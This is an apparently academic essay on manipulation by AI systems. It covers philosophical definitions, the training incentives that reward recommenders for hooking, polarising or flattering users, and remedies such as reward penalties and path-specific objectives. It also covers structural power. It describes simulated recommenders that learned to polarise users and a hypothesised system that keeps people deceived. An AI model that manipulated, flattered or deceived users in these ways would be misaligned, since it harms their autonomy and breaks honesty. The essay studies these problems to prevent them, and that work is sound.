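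The view also differs from that of Pepp and her co-authors on the cookery lesson. If the algorithm recommends the lesson only because people will watch it, and would have recommended an infuriating video just as readily, then it is indifferent to reasons even when the viewer has excellent ones. Klenk accepts the same result for the politician who uses good arguments to win elections, because she would drop them as soon as something else worked better.

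### How much the indifference view covers

One objection to Klenk's definition is that it makes far too much influence manipulative. Klenk acknowledges that it covers a great many economic transactions, since sellers seldom choose their methods in order to show buyers what reasons they have. It also seems to cover the man in the good suit, who would wear it even if it told the interview panel nothing relevant about him, yet Klenk doesn't regard dressing up for an interview as manipulation.

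He replies that his definition doesn't imply that manipulation is bad. He first asks whether an influence is manipulative and then whether it was wrong, so the suit and the song can be manipulative but harmless. He even allows that coercion may be a kind of manipulation, one that adds force and a loss of agency. The reply is consistent, but it makes the classification less useful. People who complain that a feed manipulated them mean something more serious than the effect of a job applicant's suit. To support their complaint, the indifference view needs a further account of when indifference wrongs someone.

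Generative AI makes the problem worse. Klenk compares these systems to bullshitters in Harry Frankfurt's sense, people who talk without caring whether what they say is true. He then worries that all generative AI might be manipulative, which would blur the line between its legitimate and illegitimate uses. In 2021 he saw an obstacle in principle to non-manipulative machines, because most couldn't understand even causality, let alone the relation between a reason and what it supports. That argument is less convincing now that chatbots routinely set out the reasons for and against a purchase. Klenk had already written in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* that he was no longer sure whether a machine's inability to care about reasons would make it manipulative or mean that the concept of manipulation didn't apply to it at all.

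The comparison with a bullshitter fits a model that has only learned to predict text. It fits less well once a developer also rewards correct answers, since the model then answers as it does partly because similar answers were correct in training. OpenAI rewarded several qualities, including correctness and being liked by users. Correctness therefore only partly explains any single answer from such a model, and the indifference view doesn't specify how large a part reasons must play in the explanation.

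Indifference is also hard to detect in practice. The words alone are not enough, since "you promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. Klenk suggests working out what a system would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons to this user, and comparing that with what it did produce. A large gap would be a sign of indifference. This comparison should work for the infuriating video, but it misses the politician, whose speeches are the ones an honest candidate would have given.

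Klenk (2021) tests for manipulation by asking whether an influencer would have chosen the same method if it had revealed no reasons. He applies this test to the push messages in Headspace, a meditation app. The messages are manipulative if the designers would have sent them anyway to increase use of the app, but not if the designers chose them because they remind people why they wanted to meditate. One can ask designers this question, though they may not answer truthfully. For a trained model, someone would have to change what the training rewards and see whether the behaviour persisted.

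Klenk's *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) is less committed to a definition and begins with how people experience chatbots. Users readily respond to fluent answers as if someone meant them, even when they know no one did, and Klenk argues that the ethical questions this raises don't depend on what happens inside the model. Because the systems imitate empathy and other human means of influence, he thinks it is now useful to ask whether the outputs themselves persuade or manipulate.

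He also holds that influence may still be manipulative when it serves a good end, such as healthier behaviour. In an example from his 2024 article, a digital health assistant looks at a user's purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." The assistant may be right about the meal, but on the indifference view, whether it is manipulative depends on whether it writes such messages because they help people see what is wrong with the meal or because ashamed people order fewer of them. The 2025 chapter adds that, in either case, people who routinely rely on persuasive systems may become worse at judging for themselves.

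### Being manipulated without a manipulator

So far "manipulation" has meant something that a person or a system does, but it can also describe what happens to the target. Klenk gives a separate account of this second sense in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*. He proposes that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. "Behaviour" here includes beliefs, desires and emotions as well as actions.

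In the Othello example, Iago wrongs Othello, and that wrong explains why Othello believes that Desdemona is unfaithful. If Othello had got the same belief from a bad dream, it would have been tragic, but nobody would have manipulated him. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, he could still complain about how he came to believe it. Klenk concludes that whether a belief is manipulated depends on its history, not its content.

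An injustice can help cause a belief without making it manipulated. In an example from the philosopher David Enoch, kidnappers lock a woman in a cellar that contains almost nothing but a piano. She starts playing to pass the time and comes to love it. Her captivity is an injustice and it led to her passion, but the passion isn't manipulated. According to Klenk, this is because it would also have arisen in similar circumstances without the injustice. That depends on which circumstances one holds fixed. If she had been trapped with the piano by accident, she might well have come to love it, but if she had been at home, she might never have touched one. Klenk admits that we still need a full account of the right kind of explanation.

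This account suits technology because an injustice needs no perpetrator. Klenk borrows an example from Miranda Fricker: women in the 1970s could not adequately communicate their experiences of sexual harassment because society lacked shared concepts for them. That was unjust, though no particular person was inflicting it. Similarly, Klenk says, if people are entitled to the truth, a recommender system that makes them more likely to believe falsehoods contributes to a violation of that entitlement. If the system leads someone to believe that the 2020 US election was rigged, that person has been manipulated, whether or not the system has intentions or is even the sort of thing that can be indifferent.

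This argument depends largely on the supposition that people have a general entitlement to truth that a video feed can violate. People may have a right not to be lied to, but this broader entitlement is far more controversial. Anyone who rejects it can accept Klenk's definition and still deny that the feed manipulated anyone. The account therefore moves the dispute from intentions to rights, where it may be no easier to settle.

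Klenk's argument that manipulation tracks injustice is also weaker than it first appears. In an unpublished experiment with Xun Liu and Jeffrey Hancock, he asked people to read short descriptions of typical cases, including Othello's, and to judge whether the target was deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced. Participants agreed that the cases were manipulation but disagreed about why. Klenk argues that humans evolved to recognise cheating, so most people are unlikely to be wrong about what makes something manipulation, and that injustice would explain what their different answers have in common. But injustice was not one of the four options, so the experiment gives no direct evidence that people were responding to it. People might also recognise manipulation reliably without knowing how they do it, as they recognise faces. Klenk replies that an ability people have without understanding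 it would itself need explaining.

The philosopher Nathan Wildman offers a counterexample from chess. Iago makes a series of moves that lead Othello to expect an attack on one side of the board, then attacks on the other and wins. It seems natural to say that he manipulated Othello, yet he did nothing unjust. Klenk answers that Iago kept to the rules, so Othello was perhaps fooled or duped but not manipulated. This may satisfy readers who already accept the account, but to others it will seem to rely on the very definition that the example challenges.

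The account may also include too much. Klenk discusses Langdon Winner's example of underpasses built so low that they kept some classes of people from reaching places of recreation. If all citizens are entitled to use the public beach, Klenk says, the architecture manipulates those it keeps away. But the underpasses remove an option without interfering with how anybody makes decisions. People who stay in town because they can't get to the beach are reasoning well. By Raz's distinction, this is closer to coercion than to manipulation. The excluded citizens have a strong complaint about unfairness, and calling them manipulated adds little to it.

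## How training can reward a system for changing people

A company can change how it trains its video feed without first deciding whether the feed manipulates anyone. Many machine-learning researchers therefore set aside the definition of manipulation and ask what the training rewards. If a system's reward goes up when people change, training may produce a system that changes them, even if its developers didn't intend it.

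In a simple example with invented numbers, a feed shows a user two videos in a row, and its reward is the number of minutes he watches. A calm user watches a balanced video for 5 minutes and an inflammatory one for 4. But the inflammatory video has a 50% chance of hooking him, and a hooked user watches the next inflammatory video for 9 minutes.

Two balanced videos get 5 + 5 = 10 minutes of viewing. If the feed starts with the inflammatory video, the user watches it for 4 minutes. He then has a 50% chance of being hooked, in which case he watches the second video for 9 minutes, and otherwise he stays calm and watches for 5. The average total is 4 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 11 minutes. Training on the two-video total therefore favours starting with the inflammatory video, even though the user currently prefers the balanced one. Training on one video at a time favours the balanced video, by 5 minutes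 to 4.

If the probability of hooking the user is $p$, starting with the inflammatory video brings in

$$4 + 9p + 5(1-p) = 9 + 4p$$

minutes, which is more than 10 once $p$ exceeds 0.25. The feed gives up one minute now for a chance of four extra minutes later. In a longer session a smaller chance is enough: if ten more videos follow the first and a hooked user stays hooked, anything above 2.5% makes up for the lost minute.

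Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) describe the general problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A recommender can score better by predicting its users more accurately, which is the only method its designers want. It can also score better by changing users until they are easier to predict, or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

### A path that runs through the person

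Researchers use causal influence diagrams to find such incentives. In these diagrams, squares stand for a system's decisions, diamonds for what training rewards, and circles for other relevant features of the world. Arrows run from causes to effects. In the example, one arrow runs from the choice of the first video to the minutes the user spends on it. A second runs from the same choice to the user's state, calm or hooked, and a third runs from that state to the minutes he spends on the second video.

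Tom Everitt and his co-authors defined the instrumental control incentive in *Agent Incentives* (2021). A system has one over some feature $X$ if its total reward would differ were it able to control $X$ separately from everything else its action affects. Formally, for every best policy $\pi^*$ there is some action $a$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_a}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]$$

where $U$ is the total reward and $U_{X_a}$ is what it would be if $X$ alone were as it would have been after $a$. In the example, the best policy brings in 11 minutes. If the feed showed the inflammatory video but the user stayed as calm as a balanced one would have left him, it would bring in 4 + 5 = 9. The other 2 minutes come from what the video does to him.

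This incentive can exist even when the best policy leaves the user unchanged. Suppose the inflammatory video hooks only one user in ten. Starting with it then brings in 9.4 minutes, compared with 10 for the balanced video, so the balanced video is the better choice. But if the feed could show the balanced video and still hook one user in ten, it would get 10.4 minutes. Hooking users would add 0.4 minutes, but the only available way to do it, showing the inflammatory video, loses a full minute.

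If a diagram has no path from the system's decision through the person to the reward, the system has no instrumental control incentive over the person, whatever the numbers are. If there is such a path, the system has that incentive for at least some values of the numbers. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) similarly proves that, under its definition of intention, a system can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to the reward.

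Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records of them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A causal diagram that includes only these records omits the opinions that help explain the next click. Adding those opinions reveals a path from the recommendation, through the users' opinions, to later clicks and reward. So training can reward a recommender for changing opinions that it doesn't explicitly represent.

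The flattering assistant's answer can also affect its approval rating by changing what the user believes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may be why language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, since a confident tone may have led raters to approve of mistakes.

### From an incentive to a behaviour

A system may never learn to do what its training rewards. Krueger and his co-authors therefore call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's score, *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, and *pursued* if the learner does behave that way. When training scores a feed on one video at a time, the incentive to hook users is present but hidden, because nothing that happens after the current video affects the score.

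A system can start acting on a hidden incentive when engineers change something that seems unrelated. Krueger and his co-authors tested this in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises the reward in the current round by half a point but lowers it in the next by a whole point. They trained the learners only on the current round's reward, so the learners should have defected, and ordinary ones did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better over time, so they were more likely to survive, and in large populations cooperation often spread. Cooperation is the worrying behavior here because it means giving up reward now to change the situation the learner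 will face later, as the feed does when it hooks a user.

A company could do something similar without noticing. It might train its feed one video at a time, try several versions, and keep the one with the highest watch time at the end of the month. This would tend to select versions that happen to hook users. Carroll and colleagues suspect that ordinary retraining and tuning may have this effect on platforms that train only on short-term measures.

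Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between tampering that a recommender could learn and tampering that it *exploits*. A recommender exploits tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. The two-video feed exploits tampering because it would have learned to start with the balanced video if no video could hook anyone.

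They also simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to each user from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes a simulated user more likely to click on articles from their own. The recommender learned to spend the first quarter of the session identifying each user's side. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles for about a quarter of the session, although they seldom clicked on them, and spent the second half recommending left-wing articles to get more clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't try to provoke centrists, because doing so would not have increased their clicks.

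The simulation shows that a standard learning method can find such a strategy, but it doesn't show that real feeds do, because the researchers built the polarising effect into their simulated users. The more important result for a developer may be that a crude recommender earned about as much reward by picking sources at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever had done best. Repeated training runs kept arriving at the polarising strategy even though it gained little over this simpler method.

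A language model can learn manipulation from human writing without being rewarded for its effect on people. A model that learns to predict the text of novels makes fewer errors if it can reproduce a character's guilt trip, but nobody's reaction to the guilt trip affects its score. Carroll and colleagues define "incentive" broadly enough to cover anything that reduces errors in training, so by their definition even copying is incentivised. But preventing users' reactions from affecting the score would not remove a tactic that the model learned by copying.

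### What incentives leave out

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, a survey by Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger, identifies four axes in existing notions of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They don't combine these into their own definition, because each causes problems.

Incentives are neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may fail to learn what its training rewards, and an untrained system with random settings could, by an enormous fluke, behave as manipulatively as possible. It is also unclear which variables a diagram of these incentives should show separately. A person's preferences and beliefs are hard to separate, and a trained system may not divide up the world the way the people who draw the diagram do.

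The survey defines a system as having intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This condition is meant to separate consistent patterns from accidents. Learning systems often try actions at random to learn their effects, and without the condition a single harmful trial would count as manipulation. But researchers disagree on how to measure intent, for the same reasons that it was hard to apply Ashton's own definition to a language model.

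Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The survey treats it as probably necessary for manipulation but doesn't settle what people must be unaware of. It might be how the system chooses, how its developer trained it, or that the system exists at all. Almost nobody understands a recommender in detail, so if awareness requires detailed understanding, nearly all recommenders are covert. Asking users whether they noticed a system's influence doesn't settle whether it is covert, because the question itself may prompt them to say they did.

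In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) tried to apply these ideas to law. A draft of the European Union's law on AI prohibited "purposefully manipulative" techniques without defining them, and they proposed identifying such techniques by incentive, intent and covertness. They treat covertness only as a useful proxy, because some manipulation, such as a guilt trip, can be open. They also wanted the law to protect preferences as well as behaviour, because a system might change what people want long before they act differently.

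Harm is hard to use as a criterion for manipulation because people disagree about which changes are bad. Counting all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid this disagreement, but an example in the survey makes that definition seem too broad. A system that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive.

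### Three changes to the reward

The incentive approach can yield remedies before all of this is settled. Three of them work as follows in the two-video feed.

| What training counts | Two balanced videos | Inflammatory video first |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on both videos | 10 | 11 |
| Minutes on the current video only | 5 | 4 |
| Minutes on both, minus 3 for each change in the user | 10 | 9.5 |
| Minutes on both, as if the user had not changed | 10 | 9 |

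Counting only the current video shortens the system's horizon, so it no longer gains from hooking the user. But a system with a short horizon also ignores good long-term effects. It may favour clickbait, as YouTube's early reliance on clicks did. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms first became interested in longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. Population-based training can also undo the effect of shortening the horizon. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from the changes it had caused. The method largely worked in their simple tests but not in their simulation of news recommendation.

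A penalty keeps the longer horizon but reduces the system's reward when it changes people. In the example the user changes half the time, so a penalty of $c$ minutes per change lowers the average reward by $c/2$. The average reward for the inflammatory start is then $11 - c/2$, which is less than 10 whenever $c$ is above 2. A smaller penalty does not affect the choice.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested a more elaborate penalty on simulated users. They scored each recommendation against the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if shown random items. A recommender with a long horizon and no penalty scored 7.49 on current preferences, but −0.08 on initial preferences and −1.09 on those from random recommendations. When training gave all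 three equal weight, the scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57.

The improvement on the last two measures is unsurprising, since the new training rewarded them directly. The more informative result is that engagement (the score on current preferences) fell by almost 30%. The paper calls this drop slight, but a company might not. Because the researchers designed the simulation so that the recommender would gain by shifting preferences, the drop on a real platform could be quite different.

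The remedy in the last row of the table comes from Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, and they suggest political beliefs as an example. Training calculates future reward as if the delicate part had developed without the system's interference. For the feed, the minutes on the second video are calculated for a user who is still calm. Starting with the inflammatory video then brings in 4 + 5 = 9 minutes, so the feed has no reason to give up a minute to hook him.

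Farquhar and his co-authors illustrate the idea with a robot that must reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path. A robot trained in the ordinary way pushes him into the river and collects a reward of 10. A robot trained in the new way takes the long path for a reward of 1, because its training calculates the value of the short path as if he were still standing there. But if he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. Similarly, a feed trained in the new way would not try to hook a calm user, but if he arrived already hooked, it would show him the inflammatory video for 9 minutes.

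Removing the incentive to change people also doesn't stop a system from changing them as a side effect. Suppose a calm user watches the inflammatory video for 6 minutes instead of 4. The feed will then choose that video because of the longer watch time, and will hook half its users even if training ignores the effect on them. Neither a short horizon nor the path-specific calculation prevents this. A penalty for changing users still can, but it would have to exceed 6 minutes of watch time per change.

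Farquhar and colleagues found the same limit when they tried their method on the simulated news users that Krueger and colleagues designed. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences with almost no loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations changed users' preferences, because these users become more interested in whatever they see. The method is safe only where accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and consider it hard to prove.

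### Compared with what?

Both a penalty on change and a calculation that treats the person as unchanged need a baseline, a description of how he would have been otherwise. The simplest baseline is the person as he was at the start. But people change anyway, often for the better, and a news service that left its readers' beliefs unchanged would be a failure. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone may develop an interest in politics on his own, and a recommender that relied on an old model of his tastes would keep showing him little political content.

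A better baseline might be how he would have changed without the system. But "without the system" could mean using a competitor's feed, seeing posts in order of date, or going for a walk. The 2022 simulation paper used random recommendations as an approximation, and acknowledges that its method will penalise some safe changes. People can also become more extreme without a recommender, so natural change isn't always good.

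The inflammatory video in the two-video example could be replaced with a demanding first lesson in astronomy without changing any of the numbers. A beginner watches the lesson for 4 minutes, when he would have watched something easier for 5. Half the time, the lesson turns him into an enthusiast, who then watches the next one for 9 minutes. All three remedies, with the penalty set above 2 minutes, would stop the feed from offering the lesson. The mathematics can show that training rewards a change in the person, but someone still has to decide whether the person could reasonably object to that change.

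Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make this point in general terms in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by modelling people whose standards for judging a system change while they use it. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. If training adds up his ratings as he gives them, showing him conspiracy theories is the best policy in any interaction of more than two steps.

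Using Bob's initial preferences throughout protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him even if he would otherwise have lost interest, a problem the paper calls lock-in. The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many situations the best policy is to do nothing. Its authors doubt there is a definitive answer, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

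Another suggestion is to let users set the baseline. A platform could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. Answers given in advance are useful because the feed hasn't yet shaped them. Later approval is weaker evidence. In an example from the 2024 paper, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant soothes her worries instead, because this makes her more satisfied, and she ends up happy with her diet and endorses what the assistant did.

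### Rewarding people's power instead of their preferences

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to avoid the question of which preferences count. Their system doesn't try to learn what anyone wants. It aims to preserve and increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of goals that they might have. With the setting that the paper recommends, one person's power is

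$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,2}$$

where $C_g$ is roughly the probability that she would achieve goal $g$ if she had it, with a discount for delay. Someone who can bring about whichever of four outcomes she likes has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of power. The full objective combines this measure across people and over time, and gives extra weight to those who have least.

Such a system would not be rewarded for the extra watch time or approval it could get by making people easier to please. It would presumably also have a reason not to hook the user of the video feed, if a hooked user is less able to stop watching when he wants to do something else. Because the measure allows for human error, Heitzig and Potham expect the system to offer people a manageable number of options and to ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible.

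But Heitzig and Potham also expect that a system rewarded for increasing people's power might give people false beliefs about one another. Suppose two fishermen share a lake, and each holds back only because he wrongly thinks the other would retaliate if he didn't. If they learned the truth, they would empty the lake and both would be able to achieve less, so the system has an incentive to keep them deceived. Heitzig and Potham offer this as a hypothesis, without a formal analysis, and are not sure that the behaviour would be undesirable, since it would occur only where it increased people's power overall.

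By their measure the deceived fishermen are better off, but many philosophers would say that the system manipulated them. Heitzig and Potham suggest a further penalty for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the system's own model predicts. That would discourage this deception if the system could tell what people believe and its model of them was accurate.

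## The view that the problem lies in the structure, not in any act of manipulation

Some philosophers think structural influence, which comes from the distribution of power and resources rather than from one agent's act upon another, is a bigger problem than manipulation. For example, a developer could remove every incentive its models have to change people, and all the schools in a country could still depend on it. If it then withdrew a feature, head teachers would rewrite their lesson plans, and their reasoning would be sound.

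### Interactional and structural criticism

The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar distinguish two ways of criticising a practice. An interactional critic asks whether what one party does to another violates a claim the victim has simply as a person. A structural critic looks at how the practice distributes power, knowledge and resources, and at small effects that become serious when they add up. Benn and Lazar illustrate the difference with two political campaigns. The abolitionists' case against slavery was sound whether or not anyone else supported it. A cultural group's campaign to govern itself is different because no individual has a claim to a particular distribution of power, and winning people over is part of what makes the cause worthwhile.

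They criticise what they call automated influence, the use of AI to analyse people's data and target them with interventions "intended to shape their behaviour". This includes recommender systems as well as advertising. They argue that the usual objections to it are fairly weak as complaints by individuals and much stronger as complaints about structure.

With privacy, for example, a company may need data from only a fifth of its users to train a model that predicts something sensitive, such as their sexuality. It can then make the same predictions about everyone else from details they can't avoid disclosing, such as which browser they use. A user who refuses to share more than that gains almost nothing, because other users have already shared enough to make the predictions possible. Her consent therefore means little, although nobody has broken a promise to her.

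Payment works similarly. Benn and Lazar imagine millions of people who each own one piece of a priceless jigsaw, with many pieces duplicated. A collector who buys a full set cheaply and assembles it at great expense hasn't obviously exploited any one seller. But the sellers as a group have given up something very valuable, and they would have asked for more if they had bargained together. People who give up their data also lose, as a group, the power to decide what anyone may learn from it.

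### Small chances and large groups

Benn and Lazar think that some targeted advertising manipulates people, but that any one attempt will probably fail. Even if it succeeds, little is usually at stake for the person targeted, who might buy a different brand or vote differently in an election that one vote doesn't decide. They worry more about *stochastic manipulation*, in which each intervention has a low probability of changing a given person's behaviour but the total effect on a group is substantial.

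Suppose that 5.02 million voters support one party and 4.98 million support another. A campaign gives each supporter of the larger party a 0.5% chance of switching, so about 25,100 of them switch. The smaller party then wins by about 5,005,100 votes to 4,994,900. If voters respond independently, the number who switch will almost always be within 500 of 25,100, and the campaign needs only 20,001. The campaign can therefore be practically certain to reverse the result even though it has very little chance of changing any particular voter's vote.

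This works only because the election is close and the campaign pushes everyone the same way. A video feed that nobody aimed at the election might make both parties' supporters equally likely to switch. If 0.5% of each side switched, 25,100 people would leave the larger party and 24,900 would join it, and its lead would fall from 40,000 to 39,600. Influence without steering can therefore affect many people without changing the outcome. The shared default is more worrying because the assistant's slight tendency to pick the first product in a list pushes every purchase in the same direction. It can therefore shift a market as a campaign can shift a close election.

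Benn and Lazar argue that stochastic manipulation does not gravely wrong any individual. They hold that manipulation is wrong partly because it undermines the victim's autonomy and partly because it is disrespectful, and that an attempt with little chance of success shows less disrespect. Suppose instead that successfully manipulating someone against long odds were as serious a wrong as doing so with near-certain success. They think a failed attempt can't be much less wrong than a successful one with the same odds. The campaign would then have wronged each of the 199 voters in 200 whom it failed to move almost as badly as if it had manipulated them with near-certain success. That is implausible, so they reject the supposition.

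The premise about failed attempts is doubtful. If a factory owner knowingly releases a chemical that gives each of 200 neighbours a 0.5% chance of dying, and one of them dies, the dead neighbour's complaint is much more serious than those of the 199 survivors, and the long odds do little to reduce it. If success and failure can differ this much, the *reductio* fails. Benn and Lazar may still be right about the voters, but the better reason is that each voter loses so little. They accept that people whose whole picture of the world changed because of what a feed showed them suffered a serious kind of manipulation.

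A small chance of influence can also add up over many attempts. If someone encounters 200 independent attempts to change his mind on a subject, each with a 0.5% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. A person may see that many posts in a day.

### What survives without the intention

Benn and Lazar define automated influence by what it is intended to do, so their argument doesn't automatically extend to influence that nobody intended. It covers the video feed, whose developer wants people to keep watching. It fits the flattering assistant less well, and it hardly fits the shared default at all.

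Much of the argument holds whether or not the company intends to manipulate anyone. The user who gains nothing by withholding her data is in the same position whatever the company plans to do with it. Benn and Lazar also mention the badge that marks products in Amazon's Prime scheme. It may be useful to each shopper who follows it, but together those purchases concentrate retail in one company and drive out its competitors, and they would do so even if Amazon had added the badge only for convenience. Similarly, a feed that maximises engagement can lead people to propagandists because propaganda is engaging, even if the feed's developer doesn't share the propagandists' aims.

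Nobody has tried to manipulate anyone, so the complaints about disrespect and about a few clever people swaying whole populations do not apply. The remaining complaint is that the developer *could* sway them if it chose to, and whether an unused power is objectionable is a separate question.

### Changing the situation and leaving the mind alone

Most of these examples still involve effects on what people think or want, but one person can also control another's behaviour by changing her circumstances. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) quotes an example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him after a fight with his wife, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith then climbs a water tower, and the police talk him down and bring him back with a request that the clinic keep him overnight. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a psychiatrist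 sees through the performance, but her hospital's rules force her to admit him anyway. Smith has deceived the police, but he gets the psychiatrist to admit him by leaving her no alternative, without changing her mind about anything.

Noggle calls this situational manipulation, and he points out that some of it doesn't change anyone's decision. A legislator who adds a repulsive amendment to a popular bill gets its supporters to vote against it, but one who redraws the electoral districts can win with everybody voting as before. The political scientist William Riker described such tactics as "structuring the world so you can win".

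Riker didn't think there was anything wrong with them in themselves. One of his cases is an aviation club whose chairman arranged the votes on which planes to lease so that his own favourite would win. A simplified version shows how this is possible. Three equal groups of members rank planes A, B and C as follows:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
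| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. If the chairman wants A, he holds the vote between B and C first. B wins, and then loses to A. If he wants C, he starts with A against B. Riker defends the chairman by arguing that no order of voting is neutral, so it would be odd to require him to pick one that hurts him. Noggle replies, using the example of electoral districts, that the lack of a uniquely correct map doesn't make every map equally legitimate.

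Noggle compares psychological manipulation to a trick and situational manipulation to a trap, and suggests that the second may be a power grab that exploits rules meant for something else. That seems right, and it fits Raz's view that manipulation does not change a person's options. Calling both manipulation makes it harder to see what is wrong with each.

Like the psychiatrist, the schools in the supplier case understand what is happening and do what their situation allows. But no one plays Smith's part, because a developer that changes its terms to save money hasn't structured the world to win anything from the schools. If there is something to object to, it must be a kind of power that a company can have without any such plan.

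### Power that nobody set out to use

Steven Lukes described this kind of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). For Lukes, one party exercises power over another when it affects the other in a way that is contrary to the other's interests. He discusses Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. The company kept the issue off the agenda for years without having to do much, because people anticipated how it might react. The supplier's customers adapt to it in a similar way.

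Lukes counts a harmful effect as an exercise of power only if those who caused it knew of the harm or could have found out. For example, a drug company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over the public if its scientists could have discovered the danger, even if they didn't. By this standard, the developer of the flattering assistant exercised power over its users, because it could have tested for flattery.

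Iris Marion Young went further and described injustice without any such failure. Her best-known example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because the owner is redeveloping the building. She can't find anything affordable near her job, so she buys a car to widen her search, and then she can't pay the deposit that landlords require. Everyone she deals with follows the rules, and most are decent to her. Young thinks Sandy still suffers an injustice, because many people pursuing ordinary aims have together put anyone in Sandy's position at risk of losing their home.

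Philip Pettit's theory is more precise about whose power is objectionable. In his view, a person or group dominates someone if it can interfere arbitrarily in her choices, whether or not it ever does. A slaveholder who leaves his slaves in peace still dominates them, because he can stop doing so whenever he likes. So the indispensable supplier dominates the schools if it can change their terms as it likes and they can't refuse, even if it never asks for or wants anything from them.

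As Gädeke (2020) explains in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Pettit does require the dominator to be aware of its capacity. A developer that hadn't noticed how dependent the schools were would therefore not dominate them until someone at the company noticed. This is odd, because nothing would change for the schools that day.

Suppose next that there are three suppliers instead of one. A school can leave any of them, but it needs at least one, and they all reserve the right to change their terms overnight. Pettit's followers disagree about such cases. Frank Lovett holds that "to be dominated is to have a master", and a school that hasn't yet signed with anyone has no master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) contrasts this view with that of the nineteenth-century labour movement Alex Gourevitch has studied. Its members argued that a worker who could leave any particular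 boss was still unfree, because a few people owned the land and tools and he had to work for one of them. If he has no boss at the moment, his lack of freedom can't be due to one. William Clare Roberts finds a similar idea in Marx, who thought that market forces constrain everyone, including factory owners, who must make whatever is most profitable or go out of business.

Gädeke argues that domination is always structural. A mugger in a park has power over his victim, but Gädeke doesn't count this as domination if it depends only on luck and a gun. A husband under traditional marriage law dominates his wife because laws and customs give him lasting power over her. Gädeke also recognises systemic domination, which disempowers people beyond their relation to any particular dominator. On her account, a supplier that exploits a chance shortage resembles the mugger, while one whose position depends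 on purchasing rules and on examinations that assume people use its software is more like the husband.

Pettit and Lovett can reply that structures give agents the power to dominate but don't themselves dominate anyone. Nicholas Vrousalis agrees that agents dominate, but he adds a third element, the roles and norms that uphold the dominators' position. He argues that dominators under capitalism have collective power without any shared intention. This fits the three suppliers, who needn't collude, or even think about each other, to leave the schools without a way out.

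Pettit's account seems sufficient when there is a single supplier, and it has the practical advantage of identifying whose discretion the law should limit. The version with three suppliers needs something more, because limiting one company's discretion would help that company's customers, but schools would still have to submit to some company's discretion.

### Competition keeps the products that hold people

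Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe brought structural thinking into the discussion of AI risk in 2019. They argued that people usually sort the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents, and so focus on the last step in a chain of causes, where somebody acted maliciously or a system failed. Taking a structural perspective means examining how a technology changes the environment in which people make decisions, and how that environment, including competition between companies, shapes the technology.

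As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 companies release chatbots with equal numbers of users, and 4 of the chatbots flatter people. No company trained its chatbot to flatter or knows that it does. The flattering chatbots lose 5% of their remaining users each month, and the others lose 10%. Ignoring new customers, the flattering chatbots' share of users rises from 20% to 32% after one year and 64% after three. If companies close when they have no users left, an observer will eventually find that most chatbots flatter people, and will be tempted to conclude that their developers intended it.

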